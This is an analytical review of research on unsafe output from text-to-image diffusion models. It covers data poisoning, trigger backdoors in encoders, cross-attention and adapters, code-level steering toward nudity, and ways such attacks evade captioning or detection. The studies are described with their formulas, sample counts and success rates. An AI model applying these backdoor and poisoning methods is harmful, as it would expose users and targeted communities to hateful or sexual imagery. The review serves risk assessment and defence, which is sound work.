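Pictures of women from neutral prompts had among the lowest ratings for sexualised content, about 0.6 points below pictures of men described in flattering terms. Negative descriptions raised the ratings for women by about half a point compared with neutral ones, and pictures of non-binary people from negative prompts also scored higher.

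Open models therefore still produce sexualised images from non-sexual prompts, though the prompts that trigger them may have shifted from plain mentions of women towards descriptions of unflattering features. It is harder to tell whether the problem has shrunk, because Dinkar and colleagues asked for full-length photographs and named parts of the body, which is likely to produce more bare skin than an MS COCO caption. Half of their images also came from descriptions by language models, which had instructions meant to prevent refusals, though this made no significant difference to the ratings. A fair comparison would run the 2022 prompts on the new models with the same detector. Commercial services may also filter prompts and finished images, so their rates could be quite different.

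### From alt text to picture

The usual explanation is that people on the web write sexual alt text for pictures of some groups more than others, and CLIP learns the association. The text encoder then includes it in the vector for an innocent word, and the denoiser reproduces it in the image. The denoiser can also learn to associate "Latina" with pornography directly, even if the encoder is unbiased, because it too trains on captioned pictures.

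The evidence for a link between training data and output is fairly good. Schramowski and colleagues retrieved the 100 training images closest to "japanese body" and found explicit nudity in 90% of them, compared with an average of 22% across the 50 countries. Japan also had the most nudity in the generated pictures. The pornography that Birhane and her co-authors found behind "Latina" in LAION-400M also fits the high scores for Latin American women.

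Qu and colleagues also call unsafe training images the root cause, but their comparison across models doesn't support this. They estimated that between 3.46% and 5.80% of each model's training images were unsafe, and found that models with a higher share did not tend to produce more unsafe images (Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between two rankings, was −0.33). DALL·E mini had the smallest share of hateful training images and produced the most hateful images. Four models are too few to refute the idea, though, because even a perfect match between the two rankings would occur by chance one time in 24.

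The encoder's role is less certain. Besides the tests on nine models, a study of 43 CLIP models by Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, found evidence of human-like biases about faces. But such tests compare image vectors with text vectors, and Stable Diffusion uses only the text half of CLIP. Latent Diffusion has no CLIP encoder; its developers trained its text encoder together with the denoiser, on LAION-400M. It still produced 11 flagged images from everyday captions, compared with Stable Diffusion's four. A gap that small could be chance, but Latent Diffusion's flagged images suggest that unsafe output doesn't require a CLIP encoder.

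Stable Diffusion 2.0 comes closest to a natural experiment. Its developers filtered sexual material out of the denoiser's training data but not out of the encoder's. Schramowski and colleagues found that the national bias weakened but didn't disappear. The encoder may have caused the remaining bias, or the filter may have missed some suggestive pictures. The encoder was also new, so the comparison can't separate these possibilities. None of these studies trained two denoisers on the same pictures with different encoders, which would come much closer to an answer.

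Favouring attractive images could also contribute. Stable Diffusion's later training used images that an automatic scorer had rated as beautiful, and Ghosh and Caliskan suspect that the people who rated images passed on their own biases. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested several such scorers on three fast generators, adjusting the starting noise to raise a picture's score without changing the generator's weights. With PickScore, which was trained on users' choices between pictures, the share of images that a classifier flagged as not safe for work rose by 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male ones. The prompts were plain, such as "a photo of a Black female holding a cellphone". LAION's aesthetic scorer produced a similar gap between the sexes on one of the three generators.

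This is convincing evidence that optimising images for a high score can remove people's clothing, at least with PickScore. It is only indirect evidence about Stable Diffusion, because its developers used a scorer to select training images. From samples, Qu and colleagues estimated that 0.48% of the aesthetic subset was sexually explicit, compared with 0.67% of LAION-5B's English part, so selecting for beauty apparently removed some pornography. It could still have raised the share of glamour photographs, which Qu and colleagues would not have counted as sexually explicit.

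Fine-tuning by users cannot explain the Stable Diffusion results above, because the researchers tested official versions. But it could easily raise the rate of unsafe or sexualised images for people who download an altered copy.

### The rate an attack has to beat

A poisoning attack's effect is the difference between the poisoned model's rate of unsafe or sexualised images and the original model's, measured with the same prompts, settings and detector. The detector's false alarms then affect both rates and largely cancel out. If a poisoned model returns sexualised pictures for 60% of prompts about Venezuelan women, the attack may have achieved very little, because the original model already produced many. Wu and colleagues' cat prompt is an easy test because the original model is very unlikely to respond to it with a hateful meme.

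Spillover is much harder to detect. If poisoning doubled the rate of unsafe images on everyday captions, from Stable Diffusion's 0.27% to 0.54%, a study would need roughly 9,000 images from each model for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. That is six times as many as Qu and colleagues generated per model from their everyday captions. A study that generates 100 images and finds none unsafe can only rule out rates above about 3%, more than ten times Stable Diffusion's baseline.

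## Experiments that poison the training data

Qu, Schramowski and their colleagues counted the unsafe images produced by released models that nobody had tampered with. Wu and colleagues studied how easily someone could tamper with such models. They first circulated their study in 2023 and published the final version in August 2025 at USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference.

Wu and colleagues assume that the attacker supplies the model. Companies that offer image generation often download a pretrained model or pay an outside firm to fine-tune one, so the attacker either uploads a poisoned checkpoint or works at that firm. The victims are the companies' users. In a talk on the study, the researchers give the example of a Jewish user who asks for "a photo of a kippah" and receives an antisemitic caricature. They did not test that pairing, to avoid giving anyone a working attack,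 and used cats and dogs instead.

### Twenty memes captioned as cats

The team chose four hateful memes, among them Pepe the Frog and the antisemitic "Happy Merchant". They used BLIP, which like CLIP turns images and text into comparable vectors, to find close variants of each meme in a collection of 4chan images. They captioned the variants "a photo of a cat", fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on 5, 10, 20 or 50 of them, and generated 100 images with that caption as the prompt.

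In the case described in most detail, a model trained on five samples drew some real cats and some cats with traces of the meme, such as its cartoon style. With 50 samples, the ears and whiskers had almost disappeared. Twenty samples were enough for all four memes, and five were enough for some, based on how the pictures looked and supported by a similarity score.

With five samples, the average similarity to the meme, measured between BLIP vectors, was 77.31% for Happy Merchant and 52.85% for Pepe. Unrelated pictures also score well above zero on this measure. The unaltered model's images of cats and trucks are about 60% similar to each other, so a score of 52.85% need not mean any visible resemblance.

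The attack needs fewer samples when the caption already suits the picture. With five copies of Pepe, similarity was 84.86% for the caption "cartoon frog" and 49.32% for "dog". The model could already draw cartoon frogs, so it presumably had less to learn. But this leaves the attacker with much less choice of prompt, and getting Pepe is less surprising for a user who asked for a cartoon frog than for one who asked for a cat.

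The attack did not depend on the prompt's exact wording. A model trained on "a photo of a cat" responded about as strongly to "an image of a cat" and "a picture of a cat". The attack also worked on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, with similarities of 82.37% and 79.70%.

### Why the dogs changed too

The basic attack also affected prompts for dogs, airplanes and trucks because fine-tuning changes weights that every prompt shares. The poisoned pairs train the denoiser to move the image towards the meme whenever it receives the vectors for "a photo of a cat". The vectors for "a photo of a dog" are similar, so they now have much the same effect. The training set contained only memes, so no example trained the denoiser to keep its old response to "dog".

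Wu and colleagues predicted the damage from the model's own sense of which concepts are alike. They had the unaltered model draw 100 pictures for the targeted prompt t and 100 for another prompt q, and computed

S(q, t) = mean of cos(a, b) over all pairs of pictures

where a is the BLIP vector of a picture for q and b that of a picture for t. Wu and colleagues' talk gives the similarity to "cat" as 74.57% for dogs, 66.72% for airplanes and 62.23% for trucks. (The paper has 60.49% for trucks. Even cats score only 86.67% against other cats.) After poisoning, the meme showed most strongly in the pictures of dogs and least in those of trucks, the order that S predicts.

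This is a correlation across a handful of concepts, and every test prompt began with "a photo of a", so the shared words could explain some of the spillover. They can't explain all of it, because images for everyday MS COCO captions, which vary in wording, also got much worse, as the jump in FID for Happy Merchant showed.

The size of that jump is slightly uncertain. The paper reports a score of 91.853 but gives the increase over the original 40.404 as 51.179, which implies 91.583. The lower number also fits a percentage quoted elsewhere in the paper, so 91.853 is probably a typo with two digits swapped. Adding more poisoned samples makes the problem worse for the attacker. In one series, FID rose from 46.80 with five samples to 160.26 with 50.

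### One photograph of a dog

To hide the attack, the team then added one real, correctly captioned photograph of a dog to the 20 poisoned pairs. Prompts for dogs, airplanes and trucks again produced images of what they described, although the training set contained no airplanes or trucks. The cat prompt still produced the meme. FID for Happy Merchant fell to 49.375, and for the other three memes it ended within about 2.2 points of the original model's score.

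The correction, like the damage, seems to spread through similarity. When the team used ten pictures of a cartoon automobile instead of the dog, the dog prompt still produced images 80.16% similar to the meme. The automobile captions also began with "a photo of a", so they should have helped if the shared words were the main cause of the spillover. This small experiment is arguably the best evidence for the similarity explanation.

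Hiding the attack also weakens it. Averaged over five runs with different dog photographs, similarity to the Happy Merchant meme fell by 10.92 points for the dog prompt and 5.39 points for the cat prompt. Wu and colleagues treat the second drop as slight, but it may be substantial, since a drop of about 11 points accompanied the change from the meme to an ordinary dog. Even so, the sample pictures for "cat" still show the meme's main features.

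### What the study leaves open

The attacker in these experiments controls the whole fine-tuning run, and the training data consists of the poison and at most a few clean pictures. The results therefore don't show what 20 mislabelled memes would do in someone else's large dataset. The targeted prompts also name a single thing, whereas real users combine several concepts, such as a cat asleep on a windowsill in the rain. Wu and colleagues left such prompts for later work.

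Software did all the scoring. No one from the communities that these memes attack looked at the pictures, so the study doesn't show how recognisable or hurtful those communities would find a half-formed caricature.

There is much less evidence on sexual images. The team trained a model to generate images of naked women from the cat prompt, and printed a few randomly chosen results in which it did so while still drawing dogs correctly. These results show that the attack can work for nudity, but the team gave no success rate, and there are too few pictures to estimate one.

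In another short test, the poisoned model was fine-tuned on ten pictures of a cartoon racing car, as a buyer might do for their own purposes. It then drew the car as intended, but the cat prompt still produced images more than 75% similar to Happy Merchant. Training on ten pictures of an unrelated subject is close to the mildest fine-tuning possible. A buyer who used thousands of pictures, including some of cats, might undo the attack without knowing it was there.

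### Attacks that need a trigger

Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, gave their attacker even more power. Their method, BadT2I, changes the training loss as well as the data:

L = λ · L_backdoor + (1 − λ) · L_normal

To swap dogs for cats, the first term trains the model to respond to "dog" plus the trigger as a frozen copy of the original model would respond to "cat". The second term penalises the model for departing from the frozen copy whenever the prompt lacks the trigger, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Wu and colleagues' dog photograph served the same purpose as the second term, but as a single example rather than a systematic penalty.

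For these swaps, Zhai and colleagues used 500 captioned pictures, 250 of each kind of object. They don't claim this is the smallest number that works. With the trigger present, a classifier judged that 65.8% of dog prompts produced cats and 73% of motorbike prompts produced bicycles. Stamping a fixed patch in the corner of the picture was easier and succeeded up to 98.8% of the time. FID, the usual measure of image quality, rose from 12.97 to at most 13.44, so it would not reveal the poisoning.

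The backdoor also affected words related in meaning to those used in training. A prompt with "puppy" and the trigger produced a kitten, even though "puppy" had not appeared in training. When the trigger was a phrase of common words, prompts containing only part of the phrase also activated the backdoor. The team again fixed this by training on counter-examples, this time ordinary pictures paired with fragments of the phrase.

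The corner patch still appeared after 10,000 further steps of ordinary fine-tuning. It vanished quickly once the team added the trigger, in its original position, to the captions of clean pictures. A defender would first have to discover the trigger to do this. But if the trigger is an everyday prompt like "a photo of a cat", the captions of any general collection of pictures already contain it.

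None of these swaps produced anything unsafe. Zhai and colleagues name pornography and inflammatory content as possible uses, and show cats, bicycles and watercolours.

### Poisoned data with ordinary training

Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, tested poisoning attacks in which the attacker doesn't control training. They poisoned between 1% and 20% of a dataset and trained diffusion models on it in the normal way. In one experiment, they used ImageNette, a dataset with ten classes of object. They put a small visual mark on pictures of things other than garbage trucks, captioned these "A photo of a garbage truck", and trained Stable Diffusion on the result.

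With 10% of the data poisoned, 54% of the pictures generated for the garbage truck prompt showed the wrong object together with the mark. Another 19.4% showed a garbage truck with the mark on it, though no real garbage truck in the training data had one, and 26.1% were normal. For the other prompts, FID barely changed, from 22.912 to 22.879 with one mark, presumably because the training data had plenty of correctly captioned pictures of those classes.

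Although poison made up only 10% of the dataset, it accounted for about half of the pictures captioned as garbage trucks, because ImageNette's classes are roughly equal in size. About half of the output was wrong. At 1% of the dataset, poison makes up around an eleventh of the garbage truck captions, and most of the marked pictures still showed the right object. The balance shifted near 5%. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition, but that term overstates the change, since a model that roughly reproduces the mixture it trained on would show something similar.

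The mark appeared more often in the output than in the training pictures with that caption, which can help a defender detect the poisoning. The team ran existing detectors on both the poisoned model's training data and the pictures it generated. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a random poisoned picture a higher score than a random clean one. For one detector and one mark, at a 5% poisoning rate, it rose from 0.873 on the training data to 0.990 on the generated pictures. The gains were often much smaller, and such a detector would have no added mark to find in a hateful meme captioned as a cat.

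### An attacker who can only publish images

The weakest attacker puts pictures on the web and hopes that a developer collects them. Shan, Ding and colleagues at the University of Chicago studied this case in *Nightshade* (2023), partly to give artists a weapon against companies that train on their work without permission.

Shan and colleagues observed that although diffusion models train on billions of images, often only thousands show any single concept, and an attacker who wants to ruin one prompt competes only with those. Attacks on other kinds of model had needed to poison close to 20% of the training set, which would seem impractical with billions of images. They trained one model from scratch on a million captioned pictures and continued training three released models, including Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL, on 100,000 each. Corrupting a concept took 500 to 1,000 crudely mislabelled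 pairs.

Nightshade needed about 100 poisoned images. Each one looks like what its caption describes, but small changes to the pixels give it the features of something else inside the model, so a picture that people see as a dog can teach the model about cats. Poison amounting to about 2% of the clean images related to a concept could be enough. The damage also spread to related concepts, and was weaker the less related they were. Wu and colleagues found the same spillover with a different attack. Both human raters and software judged Nightshade's results.

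Poisoning many concepts at once makes the model "implode" and produce incoherent pictures whatever the prompt, as *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) confirmed. This hurts the model's owner, but an attacker can't use a model in this state to show anyone a hateful picture.

Nightshade was designed to make prompts fail, and its experiments replaced one harmless subject with another. An attacker who wanted unsafe images would face a further obstacle, because many developers filter nudity and violence out of their data before training.

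Developers have also started using software to write captions from the training images themselves. *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Chicago group that made Nightshade, surveyed 13 generators and found that every model since DALL·E 3 whose makers describe their captioning used such software. Given a cartoon captioned "a photo of a cat", the software would write a new caption that describes a cartoon. This defeats crude mislabelling, although developers didn't adopt it as a defence.

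The same study describes an attack that gets around this by changing the pixels of a harmless picture too slightly for a person to notice, but enough that the developer's own captioning software describes something else. Models trained on these pictures and their false captions drew sunflowers when asked for a cow. The success rate was between 94% and 99% on Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL and FLUX when the attacker had full knowledge of the captioning software. It still exceeded 73% against commercial captioning services from Google and Microsoft, whose inner workings the attacker couldn't see.

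Simple defences, such as altering the images before captioning, disrupt most of these attacks until the attacker accounts for them. Running each image through a diffusion model to remove the hidden changes works better, but it makes the captions worse. Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues expect attackers and defenders to keep adapting to each other, making training more expensive. The attack is harder with unsafe pictures than with pictures of cows, because the altered image would have to fool the captioning software and get past any filter for explicit content.

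Other researchers have attacked different parts of the process. In *Losing Control*, Lapid and Dubin (2025) poisoned the training data of ControlNet, an add-on that lets users guide a picture with an outline or a pose. Their trigger is a faint mark in the guiding image, so an innocent prompt can still produce pornography. They report a high success rate. An ordinary user would be at risk only if someone had supplied a guiding image containing the mark. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) describes an attack on the later stage when developers tune a generator to people's preferences, and notes that earlier attacks mostly targeted fine-tuning or the stages before it.

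### The same twenty images in three datasets

| Study | What the attacker controls | Poisoned samples | Clean data alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | The whole fine-tuning run | 5 to 50 | None, or a few pictures |
| Zhai and colleagues | Data and training loss | 250 per swap | 250 pictures and a frozen copy of the model |
| Pan and colleagues | Data | 1% to 20% of the set | The rest of the set |
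| Shan and colleagues | Published images | About 100, or 500 to 1,000 if crude | 100,000 to a million pictures |

These sample counts say little without the last column. Suppose an attacker has 20 memes captioned "a photo of a cat".

In Wu and colleagues' basic attack, all 20 samples in the fine-tuning set are poisoned, and the cat prompt will very probably produce the meme.

In a set of 2,000 pictures, the 20 memes make up 1%, and their effect depends on how many of the other 1,980 pictures show cats. If none do, every cat caption is still paired with a meme, while the other pictures help the model keep generating dogs and trucks correctly. The attack might then succeed and be harder to notice, although the model would see each meme less often in a training run of the same length. If 200 of the other pictures show cats, the memes make up 9% of the cat captions, about the same proportion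 as in Pan and colleagues' experiment at 1% poisoning. Users would probably get cats most of the time and occasionally an image resembling the memes. This prediction extrapolates from results on garbage trucks, because none of these studies tested memes at this dilution.

Twenty poisoned memes would make up 0.000002% of a training set of a billion images. If one picture in a thousand shows a cat, the set has a million cat pictures, and reaching Nightshade's 2% would take about 20,000 poisoned images. None of these experiments is evidence that 20 would have any effect. But for a rare term with only 1,000 pictures, 20 poisoned ones are enough to reach 2%, which is worrying if the attacker's target is a small community with its own vocabulary. Even then, Shan and colleagues' 2% comes from far smaller training runs and from images made for the purpose.

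The closest web-scale experiment tested CLIP, which doesn't generate pictures. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) simulated buying expired web domains listed in LAION-400M on a budget of $1,000. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the data, made the trained model mislabel one chosen picture 60% of the time. That share is 125 times the one in the example, and all of it targeted a single picture.

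In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) ran a dilution experiment of this kind with real unsafe images, but they studied contamination and did not use false captions. They trained the same generator from scratch on different mixtures and tested each version on 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of which were meant to draw out unsafe content. The share of unsafe output was 20.6% with 96,000 unsafe images among 7.94 million, and 26.2% with the same 96,000 among one million.

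The model also trained on each unsafe image more often in the smaller set, so the team checked whether repetition was responsible. Doubling the length of training at a fixed share of 0.6% raised the rate only from 18.4% to 18.8%, whereas doubling the share added 1.6 points. So for a given amount of training, the proportion of unsafe images matters more than their number.

For the 1,000 benign prompts, the mixture made no clear difference, and between 0.5% and 1.5% of the pictures were unsafe whether the training data contained no unsafe images or 9.6%. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that contamination is "invisible to benign users", which is a little too strong because a test with 1,000 prompts per model would miss a doubling from 1% to 2% about half the time. Their training pictures also mostly had detailed, machine-written captions, which tend to mention unsafe content. The pornography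 that Birhane and her co-authors found in LAION-400M was associated with words like "Latina", and an experiment with captions of that sort could well give different results.

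## Experiments that change the weights or the program code directly

An attacker who already holds the model can poison it without a large set of mislabelled pictures. Several research groups have rewritten one part of a generator using plain text, a handful of images or no data at all. Most of these attacks are quick and do little measurable damage to normal images. Most were demonstrated with subjects such as zebras and dogs, and only one of the studies measured how often its attack produced nudity or violence.

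### The text encoder

Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022), in *Rickrolling the Artist*, retrained the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and left the rest of the model alone. They kept a frozen copy E of the original encoder and trained a second copy Ẽ to minimise

L = mean d(E(w), Ẽ(w)) + β · mean d(E(y), Ẽ(v with trigger))

where d measures how far apart two encodings are. The first term keeps ordinary text w encoded as before. The second makes any text v that contains the trigger encode like a prompt y of the attacker's choice, and β sets the balance. The training needs captions but no pictures. The denoiser stays as it was and draws y, because y is what it receives.

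A variant adds a single attribute, such as a black-and-white style, without changing the rest of the prompt. One encoder could hold 32 backdoors at once, and adding more did not worsen FID on captions without a trigger. The attack sometimes left traces of the user's original request in the image.

The usual trigger was a non-Latin letter that looks like a Latin one. Users are unlikely to type one into an English prompt by accident, so Struppek and colleagues imagine a tampered prompt-writing tool that inserts it. Whole words also work as triggers, and the team remapped "male" and the names of celebrities. An everyday word would affect far more unsuspecting users, but they would also notice the fault sooner.

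Encoder attacks can also change what happens when the trigger is absent. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, repeated the attribute attack with a black-and-white style as the target. They then tried 120 prompts that asked for black-and-white pictures in ordinary words, and 120 that asked for a plain photo or image. For each prompt they measured

drift = 1 − cos(original encoding, poisoned encoding)

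Average drift was 9.43 times as large for the black-and-white prompts as for the plain ones. The ratio was 3.17 when the target was a blurry style and 1.50 when it was dogs. The black-and-white attack also caused some requests for a black-and-white photo to produce a colour one, and the match between picture and prompt fell significantly more for the black-and-white prompts than for the plain ones.

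With dogs as the target, the average match did not change significantly (p = 0.83). Chen and Zhu's figures hardly support their description of severe failures among the worst-affected dog prompts. At the fifth percentile, CLIP similarity fell by 0.026 for dog prompts and 0.023 for unrelated ones, and at the first percentile the unrelated prompts did slightly worse.

Standard quality scores don't detect this damage because few everyday captions ask for black-and-white photographs. The damage also differs from the spillover in Wu and colleagues' cat experiments. Prompts close to the target lost the style they had asked for, while unrelated prompts did not gain it. Chen and Zhu did not test an unsafe target, but if the target were nudity, one would expect odd results for prompts about swimwear or life drawing rather than nudity in unrelated images, such as pictures of trucks.

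### Cross-attention

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *EvilEdit*, left the encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone and edited the matrices that turn its vectors into keys and values. Let a be the vector for the trigger phrase and b the vector for the target. For each matrix W, they sought a replacement W′ that minimises

‖W′a − Wb‖² + λ‖W′ − W‖²

The first term makes the new matrix treat the trigger as the old one treated the target, and the second penalises changes to the matrix. This problem has an exact solution, so the attack involves no training. If the trigger is a single vector, the edit shifts the matrix's output for any other word x by

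W(b − a) · (a·x) / (‖a‖² + λ)

Spillover moves a word's output further the more its vector has in common with the trigger's. When the trigger was "beautiful cat", either word alone could set off the backdoor. Wang and colleagues fixed this by adding terms that hold the outputs for "beautiful" and "cat" in place. In Wu and colleagues' attack, one photograph of a dog had protected other prompts in a similar way.

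The edit took about a second and changed 2.2% of the denoiser's weights. A classifier labeled all 1,000 test images for "a photo of a beautiful cat" as zebras. FID on everyday captions rose only from 16.16 to 16.29. The backdoor also survived further fine-tuning on captioned Pokémon pictures, though the paper reports a success rate of up to 90% in one place and up to 80% in another. Fine-tuning on Pokémon pictures does little to retrain the model on cats, so this was a fairly weak test.

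### Triggers defined by meaning

A defender can find a fixed trigger phrase by trying words until one produces the wrong output. In *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead made the trigger a scene, such as a cat chasing a butterfly in a yard, however the user words it. They adjusted the same key and value matrices as EvilEdit, using 11 paraphrases of the scene. The method works because sentences with the same meaning have similar encodings, which stay similar after passing through these matrices.

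On 100 new paraphrases, the attack succeeded every time with Stable Diffusion 1.5. Across five pairs of trigger and target, its success rate averaged 99.94% on that model and 99.63% on the larger SDXL. FID on Stable Diffusion 1.5 did not get worse, but the average CLIP score on clean prompts fell from 26.44 to 25.32. Images for clean prompts also differed more from the original model's after this attack than after EvilEdit.

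Keeping the trigger narrow is difficult. Without a safeguard, prompts that described only part of the scene set off the backdoor 78% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 81% on SDXL. Chen and colleagues added a term that preserves the model's original behaviour on fragments of the trigger sentence, and report that the rates fell to 3.04% and 5.72%. The method probably works less well than those figures suggest, because the test prompts came from the same kind of fragments. On separately written prompts that left out the yard, the rates were 17.8% and 30.0%. Near misses, such as a dog chasing the butterfly, activated the backdoor 6.2% and 8.0% of the time.

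A trigger that describes a cat and a butterfly is more worrying for users with benign prompts than one that uses a foreign letter, since anyone might write such a description without help from the attacker. But few people will describe that particular scene, and a broader trigger would make the backdoor easier to discover.

### Personalisation

Personalisation methods teach a generator one particular object, such as the user's own dog, from a few photographs. In *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack*, Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2023) instead supplied four to six photographs that did not match the phrase they were paired with. In one example, "beautiful car" produced a particular Chow Chow dog.

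Textual Inversion adds a new entry to the text encoder's vocabulary and learns a vector for it, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, while DreamBooth retrains the denoiser. In a comparison of the two methods, attacks using Textual Inversion succeeded 99.3% of the time, and attacks using DreamBooth succeeded 44% to 100% of the time, depending on the object and the trigger.

The two attacks differed much more in their side effects. After the Textual Inversion attack, requests for seven ordinary objects still produced the right object almost every time. After the DreamBooth attack, the average success rate for these requests ranged from 6% for fridges to 43% for dogs, compared with at least 94% before. DreamBooth had trained shared weights only on mismatched pictures, which is also how Wu and colleagues' basic attack caused side effects. Textual Inversion doesn't change the calculation for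 prompts without the new entry. Chen and Zhu found that after such an attack, pictures mostly matched prompts without the trigger about as well as before.

In one test, when three of the six training pictures showed the wrong object, Textual Inversion succeeded 75% of the time with one trigger and 49% with another. When only one picture did, it almost never worked.

Wang and colleagues ran several of these attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with zebras as the target:

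| Attack | Part changed | Success rate | FID on everyday captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Not applicable | 16.16 |
| Struppek and colleagues | Text encoder | 98.4% | 17.11 |
| Zhai and colleagues | Denoiser | 47.5% | 16.52 |
| Huang and colleagues (apparently DreamBooth) | Denoiser | 69.8% | 21.06 |
| Wang and colleagues | Cross-attention | 100% | 16.29 |

This comparison shouldn't be taken as a final ranking, because the team that ran it was promoting its own method. Zhai and colleagues had reported 65.8% for their swap of dogs for cats. The table also omits Textual Inversion, the stronger of Huang's two attacks.

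### The program code

In July 2026, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, left every learned weight as it was and added a small rule to the code of the text encoder:

h′ = h + T · s

Here h is a vector partway through the encoder, and T is 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and practically 0 otherwise. The fixed vector s points from ordinary prompts towards an unsafe concept. To find it for nudity, the team averaged the encoder's vectors for prompts that mention nudity and subtracted the average for matching prompts that don't. Adding s introduces nudity while keeping most of the requested scene. Without the trigger, the model computes essentially what it did before, so the attack should not reduce normal image quality.

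Inspecting the learned weights can't reveal this rule because none of them has changed. The vector s is saved with the model's stored numbers, so a strict comparison with the official file could reveal an extra entry. But a tool that lists only trainable weights would omit it, and the entry alone doesn't show how the program uses it. Testing the model on ordinary prompts doesn't reveal the rule either. Later fine-tuning leaves the trigger rule intact because the rule contains nothing to train.

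The team tested three generators on 10,481 everyday MS COCO captions, with and without a look-alike letter as the trigger. They used InstructBLIP, a model that answers questions about images, to check each picture for nudity or violence.

| Generator | Nudity without trigger | Nudity with trigger | Violence with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.3% | 19.3% | 27.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.6% | 46.9% | 52.4% |
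| FLUX.1 | 0.8% | 90.5% | 91.4% |

Without the trigger, at most about 0.1% of images were violent. Results were similar on 1,600 prompts from another benign set, except that the violence rate on Stable Diffusion 3.5 reached 76.8%. On the two remaining sets, nudity rates on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5 were higher, between 68% and 77%. Briglia and colleagues describe those prompts as safe too, but on one of the sets the generators produced nudity in 14% to 23% of images even without the trigger, so the everyday captions are the better test of benign prompts.

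Briglia and colleagues suggest that the newer generators respond more strongly because they have an additional, more expressive text encoder, T5. Another possibility is that Stable Diffusion 2's developers had filtered sexual images out of its training data, so the model had learned less sexual content for the attack to bring out. Filtering can't be the whole explanation, because the generators rank in the same order for violence. The study changed several things at once between generators, so it can't determine which of them caused the difference.

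A careful reader of the code could in principle find the rule. The team gave 14 machine-learning practitioners clean and altered code for two other models, one that answers questions about images and one that searches for images. In the first 15 minutes nobody raised a security concern, and most preferred the altered version of each. The researchers then warned them that a backdoor might be present and gave them five more minutes, in which one participant found one of the two backdoors. The study was small and allowed little reading time, but participants had only the relevant files to check, whereas a real buyer would have to search a whole repository.

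### From zebras to nudity

Among these attacks, only the change to the code has a measured rate of unsafe images. Struppek and colleagues deliberately chose inoffensive targets. Wang and colleagues illustrated their attack with guns but measured its success rates with zebras, and Huang and colleagues used objects such as backpacks, clocks and dogs. Two of the five targets that Chen and colleagues tried involve weapons, including a child holding a gun in a school. Both succeeded every time on each generator, but they checked only whether the attack had produced its target, not whether anyone would find the picture disturbing.

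The harmless swaps are good evidence that an attacker can redirect a prompt, and the mathematics of the encoder and cross-attention attacks is the same whether the target is a zebra or a naked person. But the swaps can't show how often a redirected prompt would produce an unsafe image. If an attack makes the denoiser behave as though the user had typed an explicit request, it should produce unsafe images about as often as that request does on the original model. Qu and colleagues' explicit template prompts produced unsafe images 69% of the time on Stable Diffusion, so even a perfect redirection to prompts like those would succeed only about 69% of the time. Struppek and colleagues accept that a backdoor fails if the generator can't generate its target at all.

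The figures for damage to normal images transfer less well to a backdoor that produces nudity. If the damage mostly affects requests similar to the target, as Chen and Zhu found for styles, a zebra backdoor mainly puts requests for zebras and similar animals at risk. A nudity backdoor would presumably put many ordinary requests for pictures of people at risk, and these are far more common.

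## Shared checkpoints, LoRA adapters and merges: attack experiments and surveys of model hubs

An attacker who has altered a generator's weights still needs someone to load them. Most people download weights from model hubs, where users upload and rate one another's work. Hugging Face hosts models of every kind. Civitai specialises in image generation and had about 3 million registered users by November 2024, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026).

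### Why adapters travel better than checkpoints

A user typically picks a checkpoint, adds one or more LoRA adapters and sets a strength α for each. For every matrix that the adapters change, the program computes

W′ = W + α₁B₁A₁ + α₂B₂A₂ + …

A poisoned checkpoint works only if the user switches to it, whereas a poisoned adapter is a much smaller download that the user adds to the checkpoint they already have. An adapter can also work on checkpoints that its maker never tried. For *Customization under Fire*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on one community checkpoint to plant a brand logo or a fraudulent web link in pictures. The attacks succeeded 94% to 100% of the time on three other checkpoints.

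Civitai lets users offer to pay for a file or picture they want, and 62% of the 4,847 requests that Ghosh and colleagues collected were for adapters. Buyers know little about the adapters they load. Most of the 100,200 adapter descriptions that Yuan and colleagues collected from Civitai did not list the words meant to activate the adapter.

### A trigger hidden in one adapter

In February 2026, Lyu, Xu and colleagues described an attack called MasqLoRA in *When LoRA Betrays*. They wanted an adapter that draws cars normally but draws a cat, a dog or a plane when the prompt asks for a "cool car". Ordinary training on a mixture of correct and mismatched pictures mostly failed, with the wrong object appearing 5.4% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 4.9% on SDXL.

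Their explanation is that the vectors for "car" and "cool car" lie close together, and a low-rank correction has few parameters to separate them. Training on correct pictures therefore shifts the output for both prompts towards cars, while training on mismatched pictures shifts it towards cats. Chen, Li and colleagues had the same problem when they poisoned adapters in the ordinary way, with success rates of about 1% or less for nudity, blood and fraudulent links.

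Wu and colleagues avoided this conflict in their basic cat attack because they retrained a full model on memes alone. An attacker willing to corrupt every image of a car also avoids it. The 5.4% therefore measures how hard it is to hide a trigger next to a harmless word, and is weak evidence of how hard it is to make an adapter whose bad output isn't hidden.

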